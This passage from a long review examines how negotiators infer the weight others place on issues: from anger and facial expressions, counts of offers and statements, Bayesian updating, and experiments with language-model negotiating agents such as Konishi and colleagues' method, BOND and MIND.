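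The index is unreliable. It supposedly runs from 0 to 72, which would limit its standard deviation to about 37, yet one group's is 65.7. The comparisons are no longer statistically significant when recalculated from the published figures. The four questions are better evidence, but they mix the size of a difference with the seller's confidence in it. Sellers might have answered 2 because they were certain that the monitor mattered slightly more to the buyer, or because they suspected that it mattered much more.

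Sellers needed only the order to find a profitable trade. To see how far they went, suppose that the buyer's payoffs were the seller's with the two issues reversed. If the seller's demands became the deal, the combined score would be

52 + 2 × (demand on hard disk − demand on monitor)

A complete trade, in which the seller gets the best level on the hard disk and the buyer gets the best level on the monitor, would yield 68 points. Sellers who saw happiness about the hard disk and anger about the monitor made demands worth 55.3 points on average. These demands achieved about a fifth of the possible gain from trading, compared with about a tenth for sellers whose buyer reacted to both issues in the same way. Sellers might have traded more in later rounds, but the researchers stopped the negotiation after the fourth because, in their experience, people begin to doubt that the other side is real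 after five or six.

The program playing the buyer had no issue weights behind its anger, so there was no correct answer about the buyer's priorities. Pietroni and colleagues describe anger about the hard disk as amplifying the sellers' bias, but if a real buyer had cared most about the hard disk, the sellers would have been right to think so. The study is therefore good evidence of what people infer from anger, but it doesn't test whether angry people really care more.

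### Faces without words

A buyer who writes that the monitor offer makes them angry has nearly stated a preference, and sellers may have responded to that statement rather than to the emotion. The other experiment therefore replaced the emotional messages with photographs. In it, 64 students at the University of Chieti in Italy played a personnel manager negotiating with a new recruit about the engine size of his company car and the distance to the resort for his annual bonus trip.

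After making an offer on both issues, each student received two freshly printed photographs supposedly taken by a hidden webcam, one while the recruit read the offer on the car and the other while he read the offer on the trip. The photographs actually showed an actor and came from a standard research collection. Every student received the same written replies from the recruit.

The students' priority was the car. When the recruit looked angry about the car and happy about the trip, the students rated the car as his priority too, with an average of 6.04 out of 7. When he looked happy about the car and angry about the trip, the average fell to 3.29. The students' demands shifted accordingly, and his emotions explained 50% of the variation in how they divided their demands between the two issues.

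Anger had a smaller effect on beliefs when shown in photographs than in written messages, at 2.75 points instead of 4.14. Students also saw less anger in the photographs than the Amsterdam students had seen in the messages. Because the country and the task differed too, this comparison doesn't establish that weaker anger leads people to infer a weaker preference. Some students may also have doubted that the negotiation was real, since they rated their belief in it at an average of only 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

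Still, the two mixed patterns had opposite effects in both experiments, so the participants must have noticed which issue each emotion was about. Contrast between the emotions can't explain this result. Psychologists who study the good cop, bad cop routine argue that a mixture of anger and kindness makes people more compliant because each emotion strengthens the other by contrast, but in that case the two patterns should have had similar effects.

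### When people infer and when they react

People can also respond to anger without learning anything about priorities from it. In *An interpersonal approach to emotion in social decision making*, van Kleef, de Dreu and Manstead (2010) set out the theory of emotions as social information, which describes two ways one person's emotion can affect another's behaviour. Observers may infer what situation would produce the emotion, or they may react emotionally themselves, for example by becoming angry in return or disliking the angry person.

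The two routes can lead to opposite behaviour. Ana may give Ben more food if she infers from his anger that he is close to his limit, but she may refuse to give him any if his anger makes her angry.

According to van Kleef and colleagues, inference has more influence when the situation is competitive and when the observer is motivated to think carefully. Emotional reactions have more influence when the situation is cooperative or the observer isn't thinking very hard. Van Kleef and Côté (2022), in *The Social Effects of Emotions*, add that people rely more on inference when they consider the emotion appropriate.

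Some of the evidence comes from experiments that change how much thought people give to the other side. In one experiment that van Kleef and colleagues describe, negotiators under little time pressure demanded more from a happy opponent than from an angry one, but the difference shrank when they were short of time. In other experiments, an opponent's anger had no such effect on people with a lot of power, who had less reason to work out what the other side wanted.

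The target of the anger also matters. Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) found that negotiators conceded more to an opponent who wrote "Your offer makes me angry" than to a happy opponent, but less to one who wrote "You make me angry". Ben would therefore do better to complain about the food than about Ana.

People also disagree about when anger is appropriate. In *Cultural Variance in the Interpersonal Effects of Anger in Negotiations*, Adam, Shirako and Maddux found that European American negotiators made larger concessions when the other side expressed anger, while Asian and Asian American negotiators made smaller ones. When the researchers presented anger as appropriate, Asian and Asian American negotiators conceded more to an angry opponent. One listener might therefore learn about a speaker's priorities from an outburst that merely offends another.

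A cooperative setting like the campsite should favour emotional reactions, although van Kleef and colleagues describe an exception. In an experiment with four-person teams, a leader gave feedback in an angry or a happy way. The leader's anger worsened teamwork among people who did not usually think things through. People who usually did so concluded from the anger that they were performing badly, and worked together better.

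Most of these experiments measure concessions on the deal as a whole, however, so they don't show that people infer priorities. Negotiators typically concluded that an angry opponent had ambitious limits, meaning that the opponent would reject anything but a good deal. If Ana thinks Ben has ambitious limits, she should offer him more of something, and it doesn't much matter what. But if she thinks food has a large weight for him, she should offer him food and ask for something in return.

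Concessions can also hide resentment. Wang, Northcraft and Van Kleef found in *Beyond negotiated outcomes* that negotiators openly conceded to an angry opponent of equal power, but felt mistreated and so secretly sabotaged the opponent afterwards. An angry negotiator may therefore win a concession without the other side learning anything about why the negotiator wanted it.

### Anger as a reason to ask questions

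The participants in Pietroni's experiments had to guess the other side's priorities, but in most negotiations people can ask. Rees, Chi and colleagues (2020), in *Anger as a trigger for information search in integrative negotiations*, argue that a counterpart's anger prompts them to ask. Across several studies, negotiators facing an angry counterpart looked for more information about that person's preferences and priorities than those facing a happy one. This search for information led to deals with more joint value.

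Morantz, in *How Angry Negotiators Can Do You a Favour*, a summary published by Queen's University in Canada, describes five studies based on negotiation scenarios. In his account, anger helps the other side because it signals that something is wrong and gives them a reason to find out what, not because it shows how much the angry person cares about the outcome. A happy counterpart gives them no such reason, and they may even try to take advantage of that person.

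Angry talk can therefore be more useful than happy talk without being a good measure of issue weights. Morantz gives the example of an employee who is angry because a supervisor has refused a raise. The supervisor might conclude that salary has a very large weight for the employee. If the supervisor asks, though, the issue with the largest weight might turn out to be one not yet under negotiation, such as a child's school fees or a job that has grown beyond its original description. Help with tuition or a better title might then solve the problem without a raise.

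Rees and colleagues compared anger with happiness, so it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from anger itself. People may ask unusually many questions when their counterpart is angry, or unusually few when their counterpart seems content. The angry party also gained proportionately more from the larger joint value, according to Morantz. Their calmer counterparts were good at discovering what the angry party wanted but did less to protect their own interests.

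### Other reasons for getting angry

Even sincere anger depends on more than the weight of an issue. A simple sketch, which leaves out most of the psychology, is that anger about an issue grows with what the person stands to lose:

anger about issue i ∝ wᵢ × (amount expected − amount offered)

Suppose Ben expects two packages each of food and water, which are worth 5 and 3 points a package to him. Ana offers him one package of food and no water. Her offer is 5 points less than he expected on food and 6 points less on water, so he may get angrier about the water although food matters more to him. To work out the relative value he places on a package of each, Ana would have to divide his anger about each issue by the number of packages he feels he has lost. She might be able to estimate how angry he is, but she rarely knows what he expected.

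The inference in Pietroni's experiments was reasonable by this standard. Sellers made fairly high demands on both issues, so the size of the demands did not explain why the buyer was angry about only one. If a seller had demanded the best possible monitor and a mediocre hard disk, anger about the monitor would have been much weaker evidence of a priority.

Anger also involves blame. In research that van Kleef and Côté describe, people took a counterpart's anger to mean that something had blocked the counterpart's goals and that the counterpart blamed someone else for it. They took sadness to mean only that the goals were blocked. Only the blocked goal is evidence of what someone wants. Ben might calmly accept losing two packages of food if Ana explained that she had children to feed, yet be furious about losing one package of firewood that she had already promised him.

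Sadness may be a better guide to issue weights than anger because it depends less on who is at fault. But listeners would have to pay attention to it. Van Kleef and colleagues report that negotiators conceded to a disappointed counterpart they thought was cooperative, but largely ignored the disappointment of one they thought was competitive.

A person's earlier behaviour can help separate these explanations. Van Kleef and Côté describe experiments in which a counterpart was either angry throughout or happy at first and angry later. People tended to attribute constant anger to the counterpart's personality, and anger that followed happiness to something they themselves had done. If Ben has been friendly for ten minutes and loses his temper when Ana asks for the food, his anger is more informative than if he has been complaining since he arrived. Even then, he could be reacting to the food,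 the size of her request or the way she asked, or he could be pretending.

Stronger anger isn't necessarily evidence of a stronger preference. The other side may take it as a threat or get angry in return. Hunsaker (2018), in *Reciprocal Anger, Threat, or Tracking*, used differences in anger intensity to distinguish these two responses from tracking, in which people use anger to work out what the other side wants or will accept.

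### Emotion in the campsite dialogues

Chawla, Clever and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues*, measured unscripted emotions in the CaSiNo campsite negotiations in three ways. They counted the emoticons for joy, sadness, anger and surprise that participants could add to their messages, and they counted words from standard lists of emotional words. They also used T5, a language model trained to recognise emotions in Twitter messages, to score each message for six emotions.

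The researchers wanted to predict campers' 1-to-5 ratings of how satisfied they were with the deal and how much they liked the other camper. The T5 scores for anger correlated at −0.217 with satisfaction and −0.295 with liking. For sadness, the correlations were −0.141 and −0.172.

The researchers then tested whether emotions added anything to what they already knew about each camper's personality, age, education, gender and ethnicity. The figures show how much of the variation in the ratings each set of information explained:

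| Information used | Satisfaction | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and demographics | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| The same, plus the camper's own emotions | 9.5% | 15.4% |
| The same, plus the other camper's emotions | 12.5% | 20.0% |

Emotions clearly helped predict how campers felt about the negotiation, although most of the variation remained unexplained. Chawla and colleagues did not test whether emotions predicted the campers' priorities. A camper can be unhappy with a deal because they lost a little of everything, so a good prediction of satisfaction doesn't show which item they wanted most.

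The examples in the paper suggest that anger would be a poor guide to priorities in these conversations. Campers used the anger emoticon when they strongly disagreed, for instance because the other camper showed no sympathy for their needs, or when they received a very unfair offer. One camper wrote, "You are not getting everything, thats just selfish". This complaint about greed would make equal sense whether the camper most wanted food, water or firewood. Some sad messages are more specific. One camper who felt that the deal kept getting worse refused to accept fewer than two packages of water.

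Happy messages are also hard to use as evidence of priorities. About 80% of the messages with emoticons included the one for joy, which campers used in small talk, when they agreed to something, and sometimes when they made a strict offer. A camper may smile while demanding all the water, so a smile doesn't reliably show that an item is unimportant.

There is also very little anger to study. Campers averaged 0.02 anger emoticons per dialogue, or about 40 in the whole collection. The T5 scores indicate more, but it isn't clear that they measure anger. They correlated at only 0.11 with the anger emoticons and 0.17 with the list of angry words.

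The most typical words in messages that T5 classified as angry were "cold", "no", "need", "thirsty" and "hungry". Campers use most of these words to argue for firewood, water or food, so the model may have been treating some ordinary preference statements as anger. If its anger scores did predict priorities, they might do so entirely because of what the campers said they needed. To show that the emotion itself adds information, researchers would have to link each emotional message to an item and check whether including the emotion improves on a prediction from the words alone. CaSiNo's private rankings would allow this test for the order of the issues, but not for their weights.

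## Statistical estimation: from statements and offers to numerical weights

Ben's anger about the food and the strength of his wording depend on a personal scale that Ana doesn't know. His choices don't depend on that scale. Suppose he already has several packages of everything, and Ana offers him two packages of water for one of food. If he refuses, however calmly, and nothing else depends on his answer, a package of food must be worth more to him than two of water, so his weight for food is more than twice his weight for water.

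### Bounds from uneven trades

The mild Ben, with weights of 5 for food, 4 for water and 3 for firewood, would accept Ana's offer, and the intense Ben, with weights of 10, 1 and 1, would refuse it. Further offers can narrow the range of possible weights. The mild Ben would refuse to give up one package of food for one of water but would give up two of food for three of water, so he values food between 1 and 1.5 times as much as water (the true ratio is 1.25).

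The intense Ben would refuse three packages of water for one of food, so his ratio of food to water is above 3. Because the campsite has only three packages of water, no swap of water for food can set an upper limit on that ratio. He would still refuse if Ana added all the firewood, since the six packages together are worth 6 points to him and the package of food is worth 10. Someone with weights of 20, 1 and 1 would answer all these offers the same way. Yet in Adjusted Winner, that person would put 91 points on food and the intense Ben would put 83. To tell them apart, Ana would need bigger piles, packages she can split, or gambles like Harsanyi's.

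A triangle can show how much each answer adds to a ranking. If the three weights must add up to one, each point in the triangle is a possible set of weights. Ben's ranking of food first, water second and firewood third leaves a sixth of the triangle. For the offer of two packages of water for one of food, a straight line divides that sixth into two equal areas, one with the weights for which he would accept and the other with those for which he would refuse. If all the weights that fit his ranking are equally likely, he is as likely to accept as to refuse, and either answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities.

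Negotiators rarely ask such tidy questions, but a counteroffer can provide similar information. If Ben turns down the mixed split and proposes the trade, in which he gets all the food and nothing else, food is probably worth more to him than water and firewood together. But he may also have proposed the trade because he thought Ana would probably accept it.

### Tactical refusals

The bounds hold only if Ben compares the offer with what he has now. In a real negotiation, he compares it with what he expects to get by holding out. The mild Ben would gain 3 points by accepting two packages of water for one of food, and 7 points if Ana raised her offer to three. Even if he might lose the trade by refusing, he does better on average to refuse when he thinks the chance of the higher offer is above 3 in 7 (about 43%). Ana would conclude from his refusal that food is worth more than twice as much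 as water to him, when it is worth only a quarter more.

If the offer is for a complete deal, Ben may also refuse because he has supplies elsewhere, thinks the division is unfair, or doesn't trust Ana to keep her side of the deal.

Acceptances are usually safer evidence, because someone who accepts a bad swap as a tactic is bound by it. They can still mislead if a camper gives up food out of pity, or accepts a poor swap because time is running out and the deal would otherwise collapse. Ana can reduce the problem by asking Ben to choose between two complete deals that are equally good for her. He then has less to gain by holding out, though he may still want to hide which one he prefers.

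### Counting offers and statements

Most programs that negotiate with people count what the other side claims and says instead of working out such bounds. *Assessing Common Errors Students Make When Negotiating* (Johnson, Roediger and colleagues, 2019) describes such methods, known as frequency models. Some measure how much of an issue a party claims in its offers. Others measure how often that amount changes, since people tend to hold firm on what matters to them and give way on the rest. Hardheaded, a program that used the second method, had the most accurate model in a 2011 competition between negotiating programs.

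For negotiations with people, Johnson and colleagues use two simple formulas from Nazari's work:

weight from offers = amount claimed for oneself ÷ amount left for the other side

weight from statements = number of favourable statements − number of unfavourable ones

A combined model averages the two weights for each issue. In her last full proposal, Ana asked for three packages of water, one of food and no firewood. Her weight from offers is 1/2 for food and 0 for firewood. The weight for water requires dividing 3 by 0, so a program needs a special rule for it. If we treat that result as very large, the order of the three issues is correct. The earlier rough count of her statements was 2 for food and −1 for firewood, which makes the combined weights 1.25 and −0.5. The true values are 4 points for food and 3 for firewood, but a negative weight would mean that Ana wanted to get rid of the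 firewood.

The estimates are wrong because the ratio measures how lopsided a demand is. Ana could sensibly make the same proposal with weights of 8, 3 and 1, and someone with her actual weights who wanted to look more generous would produce different ratios. Averaging also mixes quantities with no common unit, since there is no reason one favourable remark should count as much as claiming half of a pile.

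Johnson and colleagues tested these methods on 477 negotiations in which people bargained with a program over gold, iron, spices and bananas. Each person made an average of 3.7 offers and about two statements of preference, compared with 5.8 and 9.9 in Nazari's negotiations between people. With so few observations, two issues often end up with equal weights. In the version described in his dissertation, Johnson also treated items that neither side had claimed as ones the negotiator did not want.

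The combined model ranked the programs' priorities most accurately, and statements alone also did reasonably well. Offers alone did worse for most of the programs, but this depended on how the program bargained. One opened by claiming everything it valued most and giving away what it valued least, so its offers were informative. Others assumed the person had the same priorities and split each issue evenly, so their offers revealed almost nothing. Johnson found that the participants revealed more through their offers than through their statements. Which kind of evidence is better may therefore depend on who is negotiating.

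As a group, the participants were poor at ranking the program's priorities. The best third did about as well as the combined model, but Johnson had selected them for their accuracy. The formulas produce numerical weights, but he scored all the methods on rankings, so the study doesn't test whether a weight of 4 means twice as much as a weight of 2.

### Information in offers that people overlook

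To test whether it matters that beginners discount offers, Johnson and Gratch had people negotiate salary, bonus, stock options and holidays with a program that played the employer. They varied how much the program's offers revealed about the employer's priorities. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is better for the employee, an offer of 5 for salary, 6 for bonus, 6 for stock and 5 for holidays reveals little about what the employer wants. An offer of 4, 9, 7 and 6 is worth about the same to the employer, but it shows that the employer cares most about salary and least about the bonus. Separately, they varied whether the program estimated the person's priorities from statements alone or from both statements and offers.

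The analysis covered 232 people, 190 of whom also completed the questions about the employer's priorities. The program ranked people's priorities more accurately when it also used their offers. People became less accurate about the program's priorities when its offers revealed more, which suggests that the additional information confused them. This last finding is uncertain because the published statistics conflict. The reported F value of 1.458 would give a p value of about 0.23, well short of statistical significance, but the paper gives 0.002.

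Revealing offers still led to better deals. The two sides together earned about 106 points, compared with 102 when the offers revealed little, and the participants' own average rose from about 36 to 41 points. A revealing offer is also a logrolling offer, so people could accept a good trade without understanding why the program had proposed it. Participants got their best deals when the program made revealing offers but ignored theirs, though they were also least satisfied with those deals.

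Better estimates by the program helped less. Using people's offers to estimate what they wanted did not raise joint points overall, but it helped when the program's own offers were uninformative, perhaps because the program then had to rely on those estimates to find the trades.

### From counts to probabilities

Bayesian updating is a more principled way to use offers. An observer lists several hypotheses about a party's weights and gives each a starting probability. For each new piece of evidence, the observer multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and then rescales the results to sum to one. The resulting set of probabilities is called the posterior. Zeng and Sycara (1998), in *Bayesian Learning in Negotiation*, were among the first to model how negotiators learn in this way.

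Take the refusal of two packages of water for one of food, and suppose that Ben is equally likely to be mild or intense. The intense Ben always refuses. The mild Ben would normally accept, but he refuses as a tactic one time in four. After a refusal, the probability that he is intense is

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8

If the mild Ben refuses half the time, the probability is only 0.67. Both figures are well above the 0.2 threshold at which the mediator should prefer the trade to the mixed split. So an observer can learn from refusals that may be tactical, but needs some idea of how often people refuse for tactical reasons.

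Suppose Ana repeats the offer and Ben refuses again. If his tactics were independent the two times, the probability would rise from 0.8 to 0.94. But if Ben's preference is mild and he bluffed the first time, he will probably bluff again. If he is certain to, the probability stays at 0.8. Treating related pieces of evidence as independent makes the observer too confident.

Johnson and Gratch compared the accuracy of the counting and Bayesian approaches when people negotiate with programs (*Comparing The Accuracy of Frequentist and Bayesian Models in Human-Agent Negotiation*, 2021). The Bayesian approach has the advantage of tracking uncertainty, but it requires an explicit assumption about how a person with given weights would behave.

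Methods that estimate weights from offers usually make an assumption about how negotiators concede. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) describes a method that assumes the other side concedes at a roughly constant rate. Each hypothesis about that side's preferences combines a weight for every issue with a simple function for the value of each option. The function may rise, fall, or rise to a peak and fall again, as it would for a buyer who wants the car in June, neither earlier nor later. The method therefore estimates both which option a party wants and how much the issue matters to it. Its final estimate averages all the hypotheses according to their probabilities.

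That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose Ben proposes to keep three packages of food, one of water and one of firewood. If he is mild, the proposal is worth 22 of his 36 points, or 61%. If he is intense, it is worth 32 points, or 89%. We can compare these figures with the share u′ that we expect someone to demand at this stage, using a bell-shaped curve:

likelihood of the offer ∝ exp(−(U − u′)² / 2σ²)

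Here U is the value of the offer under a given hypothesis, and σ sets how far demands typically stray from the expected level. If we expect a demand of 80% and σ is 10 percentage points, the likelihoods are about 0.17 for the mild Ben and 0.67 for the intense one. Starting from equal probabilities, we would be 80% sure that he is intense. If we instead expect a demand of 60% because we think he has already conceded a lot, the same offer makes us 98% sure that he is mild.

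An observer who doesn't know how fast Ben is conceding can't tell whether he is intense and still asking for a lot, or mild and asking for less. More offers help only if the observer knows his pace. Ben might next give up the water and firewood but keep all the food. His demand would then fall from 61% to 42% if he is mild, but only from 89% to 83% if he is intense. He is therefore more likely to be intense if he concedes slowly, and mild if he concedes quickly.

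Researchers have also given language models only a record of offers and asked them to estimate the weights. This avoids the need for an explicit formula for concessions, but the offers are still ambiguous. Any single set of weights the model produces still depends on an implicit assumption about how people concede, which is much harder to inspect than a stated value of u′.

### Adding what people say

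*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) combines the likelihood of offers with a likelihood for statements. Each hypothesis contains a weight for every issue and a value for every option, and the method updates the hypotheses' probabilities after each negotiation round.

GPT-4.1, a language model, first reduces what a party said to a target and a stance. The target may be an issue, an option, or a comparison between two issues or two options. The stance is an attitude such as "prefer" or "oppose". For example, in "food matters to us", the target is food and the stance is "prefer".

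The method then needs the probability that a party with given weights would say this. Konishi and colleagues use Luce's choice axiom, a rule from psychology under which people choose an item with a probability proportional to its strength. For a statement in favour of issue x, this gives

P(statement in favour of x) = wₓ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_M)

where M is the number of issues. When the weights add up to one, the probability is simply the weight of the issue. The rule treats each statement as if the speaker had picked an issue at random, with heavier issues more likely to come up.

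Finally, the method multiplies each hypothesis's previous probability by the likelihood of the offer and the likelihood of the statement. It calculates the offer's likelihood using the bell-shaped curve above and an assumed path of concessions. Konishi and colleagues also assume that statements are broadly truthful.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under one, food has a weight of 0.5, and under the steeper one it has a weight of 0.8. After the statement "food matters to us", the probability of the steeper hypothesis is

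0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.62

If the party says the same thing again, the probability rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.25) = 0.72. After ten such statements, it is 0.99. An offer can have a larger effect. If the party makes the statement once and also makes an offer that is four times as likely under the steeper hypothesis, the odds are 1.6 × 4 = 6.4 to 1, a probability of 0.86.

Multiplying the likelihoods requires the offer and the statement to be independent once we know the weights, and they often aren't. If Ben asks for all the food and adds that food matters to his group, his remark explains the offer. Treating the two as separate evidence counts much of the same information twice.

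### Should repetition count as intensity?

The statement "food matters to us" is true under both hypotheses, however often it is repeated. The probability still rises with repetition because Luce's rule predicts that people talk about issues in proportion to their weights. If they did, counting statements would be the right way to estimate intensity. A person who spoke in favour of food eight times and the other issues twice in total would probably have a weight of about 0.8 for food.

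Talk about other issues would then count as evidence against a heavy weight for food. Suppose water has a weight of 0.25 under the flatter hypothesis and 0.1 under the steeper one. After two statements in favour of food, one statement in favour of water lowers the probability of the steeper hypothesis from 0.72 to 0.51. Under this rule, a polite negotiator who says something about every issue will seem to have flatter preferences than a single-minded one.

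Applying Luce's rule to Ana's statements in the campsite negotiation gives poor results. In the rough count, two of her statements favoured food and one favoured water. The weights that best fit these three statements are two thirds for food and one third for water, but her actual weights were one third for food and five twelfths for water. She had spoken up for food because Ben contested it, and Luce's rule does not adjust for what the other side has just said.

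Repetition can still show what a negotiator cares about. A negotiator who has only ten messages and spends four on food has given up chances to argue for other things. If Ana offers Ben plenty of water and he returns to food without being asked, his persistence is better evidence of his priorities than a second answer to the same question. A sensible method would therefore give full weight to a new statement, little to one that repeats an earlier answer, and more to a repetition that uses up a chance to raise something else.

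Raising the likelihood of a repeated statement to a power below one would reduce its effect on the estimate. With a power of one half for the second statement, the probability would rise from 0.62 to 0.67 instead of 0.72. Estimating the right power would require conversations in which the speakers' weights are known and differ.

More surprisingly, the method discards the words people use to express intensity. It records both "we could use some food" and "we badly need food" as a stance of "prefer" towards food. Any difference in the estimated weights comes from how often the speaker favours an issue, even though degree words such as "badly" are probably a better clue than repetition.

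Comparisons raise a similar question. In the usual form of Luce's rule, the probability of choosing food over water is the weight of food divided by the combined weight of food and water. With the weights above, this probability is 0.67 under the flatter hypothesis and 0.89 under the steeper one. A statement that food matters more than water therefore makes the steeper hypothesis more likely, even though it only ranks the two. This is somewhat reasonable, since people may be more likely to mention a large difference than a small one. But Luce's rule determines the size of the effect, which would be the same for every speaker.

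### Did the estimates improve the deals?

Konishi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated negotiation about building a sports facility. Six parties, all played by GPT-4.1, had up to 24 rounds to settle five issues. Two could veto a deal. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six parties, and 21 were acceptable to at least five, including the two with veto power.

The experiments included 500 negotiations for each method. In some, only the party leading the talks estimated the other parties' preferences, while in others every party did. The table also gives the mean squared error of the leader's estimates, measured against the true number of points each party gets from each option.

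| Method | All six agree, leader estimates | All six agree, everyone estimates | At least five agree, everyone estimates | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers and statements | 46% | 62% | 89% | 159 |
| Offers alone | 45% | 56% | 92% | 189 |
| Direct estimates by the language model | 40% | 32% | 69% | 163 |

Without explicit estimation, all six parties agreed in 37% of negotiations and at least five agreed in 76%. Tracking offers alone raised full agreement by 19 points, and adding statements raised it by another 6, to 62%. With 500 runs of each method, the 6-point gain is about twice its standard error, so it could be partly luck. When only the leader estimated preferences, adding statements made almost no difference. Using offers alone also led slightly more often to a deal that at least five parties could accept.

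The errors follow a similar pattern. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was about 12.6 points per option with statements and 13.7 without them. Most of this improvement came from the environmental party, whose mean squared error fell from 324 to 201. For the mayor, adding statements raised the mean squared error from 112 to 159. Perhaps some parties talk more openly about their preferences than others.

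In the direct method, the language model guessed how many points each option was worth to each party. Its average error was almost the same as the combined method's, yet when all parties used it, full agreement was less common than with no estimation. Konishi and colleagues suggest that the combined method did better because its accuracy was more balanced across the parties. That explanation is not very convincing, since the combined method's errors ranged from 99 to 217 and the direct method's from 96 to 238. These errors describe only the leader's estimates, so they may not reflect mistakes by the other five parties.

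Another possible explanation is that mean squared error counts some mistakes that hardly matter. If the leader overestimates every option on an issue by 10 points, the error is large, but the leader still knows which option the party prefers and by how much. Confusing two options can spoil a deal even if the error is smaller. The method also doesn't estimate the least that each party would accept, which matters when only three deals satisfy everyone.

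The study is therefore moderate evidence that statements add useful information to offers, but it doesn't show that this information is about intensity. Its error measure combines errors about which option a party wants with errors about how much the issue matters to that party, so statements could improve the score by revealing only the preferred options. The parties were also copies of the model that interpreted their statements, and a model may interpret its own way of expressing preferences more accurately than a human negotiator's.

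The choice of hypotheses limits what any such method can learn. Konishi and colleagues note that the number of hypotheses grows factorially with the number of issues, as does the number of rankings. If a program allows only one set of weights for each ranking, it cannot distinguish the mild Ben from the intense one, however much evidence it has. It needs at least two hypotheses that rank the issues in the same order but have different gaps between the weights.

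### Probabilities over rankings

Cui and Lin's system, BOND, gives a probability to each of the six possible priority orders in the campsite game. An 8-billion-parameter language model scores how well the dialogue fits each order, and a Bayesian calculation turns the scores into posterior probabilities. Using this system as the teacher, they then trained another 8-billion-parameter model, the student, to write similar probabilities directly, along with its next move in the negotiation.

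Exact match accuracy does not measure how confident a prediction is, so Cui and Lin use the Brier score. For each of the six orders, they square the difference between its predicted probability and the truth, which is 1 for the correct order and 0 for the others, and then average the six squares. A perfect prediction scores 0, and giving every order a probability of one sixth scores 5/36, or about 0.139.

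On 1,054 predictions from 150 dialogues, the average scores were:

| System | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.085 |
| Student | 0.114 |
| Equal probability for every order | 0.139 |
| Prompted 70-billion-parameter model | 0.194 |

A system that always gave the correct order the same probability and split the rest evenly among the other orders would match the teacher's score by giving the correct order 35%, and the student's by giving it about 25%. These are modest improvements on an even guess of one in six, partly because the average includes early turns, when the campers have revealed little. At the first turn, the student did slightly worse than an even guess.

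The student was also overconfident. On average, it gave the order it ranked as most likely a probability of 73%, but that order was correct only 52% of the time. A negotiator who trusted the 73% would ask too few questions before proposing a trade.

The large model did worse than an even guess because it often gave high probability to a wrong order. Cui and Lin prompted it for the order five times and used the share of answers for each order as its probability. If all five answers agree on a wrong order, the score is 0.333. A system that always put all its probability on one order would score 0.194 if it was right about 42% of the time. The large model may therefore have inferred a fair amount about the campers' priorities and still scored badly. Five answers also give only a crude estimate of a model's confidence.

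Cui and Lin also tried scoring each message separately and multiplying the results, as in textbook Bayesian updating. The resulting probabilities were worse than an even guess at every setting they tested. One reason may be that many messages, such as Ben's last one, make little sense alone. Konishi and colleagues' method may have the same problem, because it also breaks a conversation into separate signals.

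In Cui and Lin's formula, the teacher scores the whole dialogue up to each turn, then multiplies that score by the probabilities from the previous turn, which already reflect the earlier messages. A message at the start of the conversation can therefore influence the result again at every later turn. Cui and Lin limit this effect by flattening the scores and capping extreme values. The calculation has the form of a Bayesian update, but they don't claim that the scores are true likelihoods.

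Even accurate probabilities over the six possible orders of the three issues would not show how strongly a negotiator cares about each one. To estimate that, the program would need the continuous weights that Cui and Lin suggest for larger problems. The calculation would be easy. If the three weights add up to one and vary in steps of 0.05, there are only 171 combinations in which every issue has some weight, and a computer can update the probability of each combination after every message.

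Getting the likelihoods right would be much harder. The program would need an estimate of how much more often people say they would "much rather" have water when their weights are 8, 3 and 1 than when they are 5, 4 and 3. Neither CaSiNo nor DealOrNoDeal combines full conversations with varying weights, so for now anyone building such a program has to assume the likelihoods for statements, as Konishi and colleagues did when they adopted Luce's rule.

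## Simulations with language-model agents: reading intensity and acting on it

Researchers who use language models as negotiators can both study full conversations and choose how much weight each agent gives each issue. They can also ask an agent what it thinks the others want and compare its answer with the others' hidden weights.

### Travellers with hidden scores

Do, Yoon and Jung (2026), in *MIND*, tested directly whether agents can infer intensity. Groups of two to four simulated travellers, all played by GPT-4.1-mini, plan a trip together. Each traveller has a private willingness score for every preference, such as a non-smoking room or cheap restaurants, from 1 (indifferent) to 10 (won't give it up). The travellers are invented, and a language model made up many of the survey answers behind their scores.

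The group settles one item at a time. One traveller makes a proposal with a short reason, in a tone that matches their score. Each of the others guesses the proposer's score from the wording, compares it with their own, decides whether to push, compromise or yield, and votes. If the group hasn't agreed after three rounds of voting, it adopts the preference of whoever has the highest score.

In one conversation, a proposer with a score of 10 cites "a strict non-smoking requirement due to health reasons". The other two guess that the score is 10 and 9, and both agree to the proposal. In another, a proposer with a score of 5 argues for well-rated restaurants because the group "should aim for reliable quality", and the other two both guess 7.

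Over 359 such guesses, the average error was 1.27 points and the correlation between guessed and true scores was 0.69. Guesses were within one point of the true score 67.7% of the time and within two points 90.2% of the time. These figures measure intensity because each guess is about the strength of a single preference, not its place in a ranking.

### A code that every speaker shares

The prompts supply much of the mapping between scores and wording. Speakers are instructed to sound strict if their score is 9 or 10, firm for 7 or 8, warm for 4 to 6 and neutral for 1 to 3. Listeners are told that "must" and "essential" point to a 9 or 10, and that "prefer" and "nice to have" point to a score between 1 and 4. All speakers therefore use the same scale, which the listener is also given, whereas human speakers each have their own. The same model also writes and reads the messages, which probably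 makes them easier to interpret.

The accuracy is lower than one might expect given all this help. A listener who always recognised the tone and guessed near the middle of that tone's score range would never be more than one point off, but the agents were further off than that in almost a third of cases.

The figures also depend on how the true scores were spread. If the scores were split evenly among 6, 7 and 8, always guessing 7 would be within one point every time, with an average error of about 0.67. If they were spread evenly from 1 to 10, always guessing 5 would be within two points only half the time, with an average error of 2.5. Do and colleagues formed groups to have at least three conflicts over preferences scored between 6 and 8, so many of the scores are probably in that range, although their example conversations also include scores of 2, 4, 5 and 10. Without the full distribution,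 we can't tell whether an average error of 1.27 is lower than a constant guess would give.

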